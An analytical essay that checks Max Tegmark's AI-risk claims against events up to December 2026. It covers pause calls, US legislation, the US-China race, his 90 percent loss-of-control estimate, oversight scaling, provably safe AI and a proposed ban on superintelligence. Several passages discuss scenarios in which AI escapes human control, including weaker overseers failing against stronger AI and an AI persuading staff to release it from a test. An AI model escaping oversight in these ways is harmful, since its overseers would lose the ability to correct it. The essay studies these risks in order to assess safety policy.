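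Tegmark blamed the failure on competition between companies. He told The Guardian in September 2023 that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were "trapped in this race to the bottom", and that "no company can pause alone". At the time, his audience had only his word for what the leaders wanted. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown that September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. These events fit Tegmark's description, though they don't prove what the leaders thought in 2023.

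The stronger statement, that no company can pause alone, has only partly held up. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 because it fell short in alignment tests, even though rivals were still releasing their models. OpenAI released a successor in November. One company can evidently hold back one product for a while, but that is much less than the letter asked for. Amodei opposes a general pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes instead that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, with outside testing and government power to block risky training.

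### Whether the benefits needed stronger models

Tegmark argued to the US Senate in October 2023 that a pause would sacrifice few of AI's benefits. His *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023) divided AI into narrow systems built for one task, controllable general-purpose systems, and uncontrollable systems far beyond human ability. He wrote that the current generation, with further refinement and creative use, could provide nearly all the benefits anyone had yet conceived, that growth would keep speeding up for decades, and that "we do not need more powerful systems to reap these benefits."

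Hurricane forecasting supports him. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that a specialised Google DeepMind model now makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model's developers did not need general-purpose AI to achieve this.

Tegmark's claim that nobody needed anything stronger than the models of 2023 has failed, at least for mathematics, which is part of the scientific discovery he had listed among AI's benefits. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI, and Khanna, Putterman and Song published a fast method for finding the shortest set of links that connects all the points of a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model, had supplied the main ideas. GPT-4 could not have produced such results,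 however cleverly people used it.

A more modest version of his claim still holds. His controllable general-purpose category allowed for systems that exceed the brightest people "in some domains", and today's mathematical AI models arguably belong in it. All of these benefits have come without superintelligence, which does not yet exist. It is not yet known whether some future benefit, such as a cure for ageing, would require it.

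In his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark used the term "tool AI" for systems that people can control and that help them reach particular goals. He proposed going "full steam ahead" with it under national safety standards. His examples included self-driving cars, customised education and the AI behind that year's Nobel Prize. A month later, according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*, he told an audience in Lisbon that AGI was "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", and that people could separate beneficial AI from the dangerous kind.

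That separation has become harder to make. A hurricane model is a tool because it can only forecast storms. A general model that proves a theorem on request is also a tool by Tegmark's definition, as long as its users control it. But the same sort of model can run for days as an agent, and OpenAI's July incident began with agents working on an assigned task. Whether a system counts as tool AI therefore depends on how well people control it in use, which nobody can determine from its design or name. A regulator would have to test for that control, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the newest models are becoming harder to oversee.

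### Regulation and lobbying

Tegmark asked the Senate to require licences, as in drug approval, with the burden of proof on the developer. He also asked that large purchases of computing power and large training runs be registered. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals before Congress that contain several of his demands. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

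| Tegmark's demand, October 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent audit and a licence before deployment | Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release; not law |
| A central federal authority for general-purpose AI | All three proposals would create one; none is law |
| Developers liable for harm | The draft SAFE AI Act covers models' unintended actions against third parties |
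| Registration of large training runs | Biden's order required reports on the largest runs, until Trump revoked it |

The table measures his influence at most. Tegmark did not forecast that Congress would act, and other people had similar ideas.

In the Semafor interview with Albergotti, Tegmark said that if politicians listened to voters instead of lobbyists, there would be safety standards, and "they will cause there to be a pause." He cited a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. Some standards now exist. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Neither law has caused a pause. But Tegmark had stricter standards in mind, closer to those of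 the American drug regulator, which can keep a product off the market until its maker has proved it safe. His claim about standards of that kind can't be judged yet.

The nearest thing to a pause was a set of requests from the US government, made without any such law. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while it assessed the model, and had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These requests delayed public access to finished models but did not stop the training of new ones.

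Tegmark blames lobbyists for the weakness of the rules. The best test of this is SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to have safety plans and a way to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict state rules. These actions fit Tegmark's account, but some academics and Democratic members of Congress also opposed SB 1047, and Newsom objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings. Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

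By 2026 the industry was even more divided. Amodei was asking for binding rules, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed his plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect the companies that wrote them. Lobbying has clearly weakened or delayed some laws, so Tegmark's claim has partly held up. But it can't explain why Congress still has not acted now that several of the largest companies say they want it to. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark gave a more innocent explanation, that AI was new and regulators had not yet had time to catch up.

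His other argument for regulation was that the industry needed it too. In the Senate statement he attributed the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to a faulty component, poor training and weak oversight. He wrote that the accident led to "a near-complete shuttering" of the American nuclear industry, with no new plants authorised for over 30 years, and argued that an AI disaster could do the same to the AI industry.

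American reactors already needed a federal licence when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, so they were under the kind of system Tegmark was recommending, though he would say that it was too lax. Orders for new reactors had also collapsed before the accident, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. The accident badly hurt an industry that was already declining, whereas AI companies are growing very fast and would probably be harder to shut down.

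The prediction about AI is conditional on a catastrophe, and none has happened, so it can't be judged yet. The break-in at Hugging Face gives a small indication of how politicians might react. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action. But the companies went on releasing models, and by early December Congress had passed none of the three proposals. An incident of that size is evidently not enough to produce the kind of backlash Tegmark fears.

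### The race with China

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would not. Since 2023, Tegmark has answered that the contest is a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race gains an advantage over the loser, but he argues in *The Hopium Wars* that both sides will suffer enormous losses as soon as either builds AGI, because whoever builds it first will be unable to control it.

The argument depends on the chance of losing control. Call that chance *q*. Suppose that winning the race is worth *W* to a country that keeps control of its AGI, that losing control is worth *D*, and that a world in which both countries hold back is worth *S*. Mutual restraint is then better than victory when

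*S* > (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD*.

With made-up values of *W* = 100, *S* = 60 and *D* = 0, restraint is better if *q* is above 40 percent. If *q* is only 10 percent, restraint is better only if *D*, the value of losing control, is below −300. Someone who thinks extinction is immeasurably bad will therefore agree with Tegmark even when *q* is low, while someone who trusts the engineers to keep control will see an ordinary arms race worth winning.

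Another difficulty is that a country gets *S* only if its rival also holds back. If China were certain to build an uncontrollable AGI, the United States would gain nothing by abstaining, because it would share in the disaster anyway. "The only winning move is not to play", a line Tegmark likes to quote from the film *WarGames*, is good advice only if one side's restraint makes the other's more likely.

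Tegmark believes each government would stop its own companies from building superintelligence because it has its own reasons to. In an interview with Semafor, he called the China problem "overhyped" and said that lobbyists used it to derail regulation. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in control and is terrified that a Chinese company might build a superintelligence and overthrow it. He also said, correctly, that China had cracked down on its technology companies more than America had. China has required public chatbots to pass a government review since 2023, though its rules address political content more than loss of control.

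In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark writes that it is "logical" for countries to adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft. He advocates this strategy but, contrary to some summaries, does not predict that the United States and China will restrain AGI. He does consider it "likely" that international coordination will follow once key countries have national standards. In Lisbon he went further, saying that no government, "including the Chinese government", had an incentive to build an AGI that would take away its power.

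Events in 2026 give this some support. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. In November China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

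Tegmark expected coordination to follow national standards, but the two governments began talking about shared limits before the United States had any binding national standard for advanced AI. The talks have produced little that anyone could enforce. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement after the meeting. It is too early to judge Tegmark's forecast, because the United States still has no binding standard.

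Neither country has stopped its companies from trying to build AGI, either. Leaders who want to keep their power may still race if they believe their own engineers will keep control. Tegmark's opponents in the essay hold that belief. His main target was Amodei, who had proposed that a coalition of democracies secure an advantage by "scaling quickly" and by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. Tegmark predicted that if the West followed this plan, China would almost certainly do the same and both sides would cut corners on safety. Both sides are racing and there has been some corner-cutting, but this began before Amodei's proposal, so it isn't evidence that the proposal caused either.

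An agreement would also need a way to check compliance. Tegmark suggested in 2023 that governments start with the largest computing centres, which use so much power that they are visible from space. In the same interview he said that researchers would eventually match GPT-4 with vastly less hardware, and that the human brain proves this is possible. If he is right, inspectors could rely on counting data centres only for a limited time.

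## The 90 percent estimate, provable safety and the call for a ban

Tegmark's case against racing China depends on the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. In May 2025, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he said he had calculated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He said it was not enough for companies trying to build superintelligence to say "we feel good about it", and he wanted each of them to calculate what he calls the Compton constant, the probability that humans lose control of such a system.

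### The Compton constant

The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some of the project's physicists worried that the explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, which would release more heat and burn up the atmosphere. They calculated that the hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, and the test went ahead.

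Sources disagree about the risk Compton accepted. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, wrote that he would have stopped the project if the odds had been above roughly three in a million, and that they came out slightly lower. The Guardian gives the figure as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), the paper in which Tegmark and three of his students introduced the term, gives less than three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure, and calls the story apocryphal.

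Engels and colleagues found that weaker AI systems often fail to control stronger ones, and that they fail more often as the gap in ability grows. The paper's main text does not put the Compton constant for superintelligence at 90 percent, but suggests that later work could estimate the constant from more realistic experiments. The 90 percent figure is therefore Tegmark's own extrapolation, and it deserves less confidence than a published result.

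The 90 percent figure is also a conditional probability, not the overall chance that AI will end the world. It applies if somebody builds a superintelligence and relies on one method of oversight, in which trusted AI systems supervise slightly stronger ones, which then supervise stronger ones still. If the chance of that were 30 percent, the risk from it would be 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 percent. Other routes to disaster would add to the total.

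The answer depends heavily on how far the superintelligence is ahead of its overseers. Chess ratings give a simple illustration, though this is not the paper's calculation. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to win a fraction

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

of their games, if we ignore draws. The weaker side wins about 24 percent of the time at a gap of 200 points, 9 percent at 400 and 1 percent at 800. If the weaker side is humanity and its AI helpers, the risk of losing is 76, 91 or 99 percent. Nobody knows how large the gap would be for a machine that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can say which of these is closest.

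The formula also assumes an opponent trying to win. A superintelligence that shared its makers' goals would not be an opponent, and much weaker overseers could supervise it without coming to harm. A 90 percent risk of losing control therefore assumes that developers will probably fail both to give the AI the right goals and to contain it. Many of Tegmark's critics disagree with him more about whether developers will get the goals right than about whether they could contain the AI.

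The single figure may be too reassuring, because Engels and colleagues note that people might have to pass the same test each time a new system arrives. If the chance of failure is *p* each time, and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls below half after seven tests if *p* is 10 percent, and after 69 tests if *p* is 1 percent. Even with a low Compton constant, the total risk would therefore become large if companies kept releasing a new superintelligence every few months.

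Other experts' estimates range from almost nothing to almost certain. Engels and colleagues report that Yann LeCun considers the probability negligible and that Dario Amodei has put it at 10 to 20 percent, while Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton thought loss of control the default outcome. Hinton gave a lower figure in December 2024, a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years, but that is a different question, because people could lose control and survive, or nobody might build a superintelligence in that time. The AI researchers in the surveys described earlier, whose median estimates were 5 or 10 percent, were also asked a different question, about AI's overall effects. Tegmark's 90 percent is at the high end partly because he assumes that the superintelligence already exists.

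His policy argument doesn't depend on an estimate that high. American regulators want the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year, as the paper points out. If Amodei's 10 percent estimate is right, the risk from AI is far greater than the risk allowed for a reactor, and the outcome would be worse.

The estimate cannot be tested yet, and a single outcome would be only partial evidence for or against it. If people built a superintelligence, keeping control of it would be 8.5 times as likely under a 15 percent risk as under a 90 percent risk, and losing control would be six times as likely under the 90 percent risk. Tegmark hoped that a risk figure agreed on by several companies would create the "political will" for global safety rules, but no leading company appears to have published such a calculation.

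### Provably safe systems

Tegmark's answer to the control problem is mathematical proof. He has written on FLI's website that he would trust a superintelligence to be beneficial only if he could prove that it was, "since no matter how smart it is, it can't do the impossible". He proposes formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has written about AI safety since the 2000s, describe how this might work for AGI in *Provably safe systems* (2023).

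Their plan starts with a neural network discovering the knowledge or algorithm needed for a task. Neural networks are good at this but store what they learn in a form nobody can easily read, so AI next turns it into an ordinary program and finds a proof that the program meets its specification. Either an AI writes the program directly, or researchers extract the algorithm from the network using mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gave a toy example. His group trained a network to add numbers, automatically converted what it had learned into a short Python program, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those the network had never seen.

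A simple checker then goes through the proof line by line. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, so people can use a proof from an AI they don't trust. If the AI has made a mistake or tried to cheat, the checker rejects the proof. Finally, chips and operating systems run only programs that come with a valid proof. Humans still decide what the specification should require, with AI's help.

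Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. They used a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, in which a terrorist group uses AGI to make and spread a virus. They argued that proofs could stop the group at every stage by preventing the design software from designing the virus, the DNA synthesis machine from making it, and the drones from spreading it. They predicted that all this would "soon be technically feasible" and called this approach the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI.

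Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that a proof is about symbols rather than the physical world, where the danger is. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally checked the lander's software, but this showed only that the program would not fail because of its own bugs. It did not rule out a faulty transistor or a failed landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

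Proofs about biology are harder still. Dickson argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body over years. The best cell simulation he could find, from 2022, modelled a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and simulating one would also require accurate data on its initial state.

One commenter on the post replied that Dickson had made the task harder than necessary. The proposal included synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, which requires a check against a list of those pathogens but not a simulated body. Such machines would be useful, but they would not stop an AI from designing a pathogen that isn't on the list.

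Omohundro went further in his replies to Dickson, saying that physicists already have complete laws for everyday conditions, that engineers have good formal models of their own fields, and that people can design systems from the start to be easy to verify. His main concern was infrastructure, meaning software without security holes and hardware that does not leak secrets. Another commenter liked the idea of programs that carry proofs but still thought the larger ambition unrealistic. A program can carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions, but nobody knows how to specify that it will never trigger an undiscovered bug in somebody else's database through a series of innocent-looking requests, because that would require knowing everything in the world that the program might break.

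A broader version of the approach doesn't require certainty. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), which Tegmark co-wrote, describes three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that connects them. The verifier may produce an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a complete proof, and the world model need only cover what matters for the specification. This answers Dickson's complaint that advocates expect zero risk, but his main objection remains, because the limit is only as good as the world model behind it.

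### Two tests in 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that AI might be about to catch up with people at proving theorems. That forecast held up, and the effect on software is clear. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (collections of ready-made code that other programs use) and found bugs that people had missed for years. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 example of a fully verified system was seL4, the core of an operating system, which had taken people a "gargantuan effort". According to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) by the programmer Alperen Keles, Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code for the Anthropic project alone.

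Claude's proofs are much narrower than the ones Tegmark and Omohundro want. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs, which exit without a crash or memory error on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. They apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. A library could pass and still give the wrong answer. Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had expected that AI would make proofs easy to produce and that the hard part would be specifying what the software ought to do. Not crashing is one of the easiest requirements to specify, unlike not harming people, which may be the hardest.

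The 123 libraries are also ordinary software, and the AI that wrote the proofs is itself an unverified neural network. To apply the plan to an existing AI, researchers would have to extract what the network has learned. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Lindsey explained that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and that the company needs help now to catch and explain misbehaviour. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

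This does not make the plan impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro expected the finished programs to contain no neural networks, and AI can already write useful programs of that kind directly. But the most capable AI systems are all neural networks, and nobody has turned one into a readable program that does the same work. The specifications are also still missing, and no chipmaker sells processors that refuse to run unproven code. The prediction that provably safe AGI would "soon" be feasible has partly held up, because AI can now find the proofs.

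Zac Hatfield-Dodds's assessment of the approach, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, now looks the most sensible. He supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. Fewer security holes would make it harder for an AI to break out of a test or into another company's computers, but would not stop it from persuading an employee to let it out.

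### The Statement on Superintelligence

In his talk on provable safety, Tegmark said that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, like selling a drug without them. On 22 October 2025, FLI launched a campaign for a version of this demand, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The press release containing the text, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is now dated March 2026 on FLI's website.

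The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, also signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Prince Harry and Meghan. FLI had gained a much wider public following, but the heads of the leading AI companies, who could have carried out its request themselves, did not sign. Two of them, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, had signed the Asilomar Principles in 2017.

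FLI published a poll of Americans at the same time. Only 5 percent supported the status quo, which the press release describes as unregulated development, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 64 percent thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. Tegmark summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 percent from 100, which counts everyone who was unsure, or who wanted some regulation and fast progress, as an opponent of the race. The 64 percent is a better measure of support for the statement, but the question's wording also encouraged agreement, since few people would tell a pollster that they want a dangerous technology before anyone knows it is safe. A question that mentioned what they might give up by waiting, such as new medicines, could have produced a lower figure.

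Tegmark defended the proposal in November 2025 on the podcast *Doom Debates* against Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House. Ball has argued that nobody can define superintelligence well enough to write a law against it. FLI's press release defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The definition doesn't specify which tasks count, and current models already outperform nearly everyone at some cognitive tasks. Tegmark answers that regulators don't need a perfect definition if developers have to prove that their products are safe, as drug companies do.

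The comparison with drugs is imperfect, because a drug company may develop whatever it likes and needs permission to test it on people and sell it, whereas the statement would prohibit development itself. Tegmark's reason for the difference is that a superintelligence might escape before anyone applied for a licence. But a regulator would then have to judge a system before it existed, from its design and the size of its training run. Russell, one of the signatories, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, although its text uses the word "prohibition".

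Ball's second objection is about enforcement. Without experiments, scientists can hardly agree that superintelligence is safe, so somebody would need permission to run them, and somebody would have to stop everyone else. Ball fears that this would concentrate enormous power in one government or international body, which could be more dangerous than competition between companies. Tegmark believes that the race will concentrate power, first in one company and then in a machine. Both dangers are real. Omohundro conceded to Dickson's commenters that his own designs for lasting safety require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and whoever controlled that infrastructure would be very powerful.

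In principle, a proof would let scientists agree that a system is safe without building it first. The 2026 work suggests that such proofs are a long way off for anything like today's models, so the statement's first condition could keep the prohibition in place for a very long time, which its supporters might be content with.

Tegmark said in November 2024 that AI should face the same kind of regulation as human cloning and bioweapons, Nextgov reported. The bans on both show that countries can agree to leave a technology alone, but superintelligence would be more tempting than either. A cloned human offers no military advantage, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons programme for years after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

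No country has adopted the prohibition. FLI began a multimillion-dollar advertising and lobbying campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and in March a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups published shared principles on AI. None of the bills now before Congress would ban superintelligence until scientists and the public agree to it.

Like the pause letter, the statement is a demand. It would succeed if the United States and China both made it illegal to develop superintelligence, could detect violations, and had an agreed way to decide when the two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, had been met. The statement doesn't specify what share of scientists makes a consensus or who would measure public support. The absence of superintelligence in 2030 would not by itself show success, because engineers might have tried to build it and failed.
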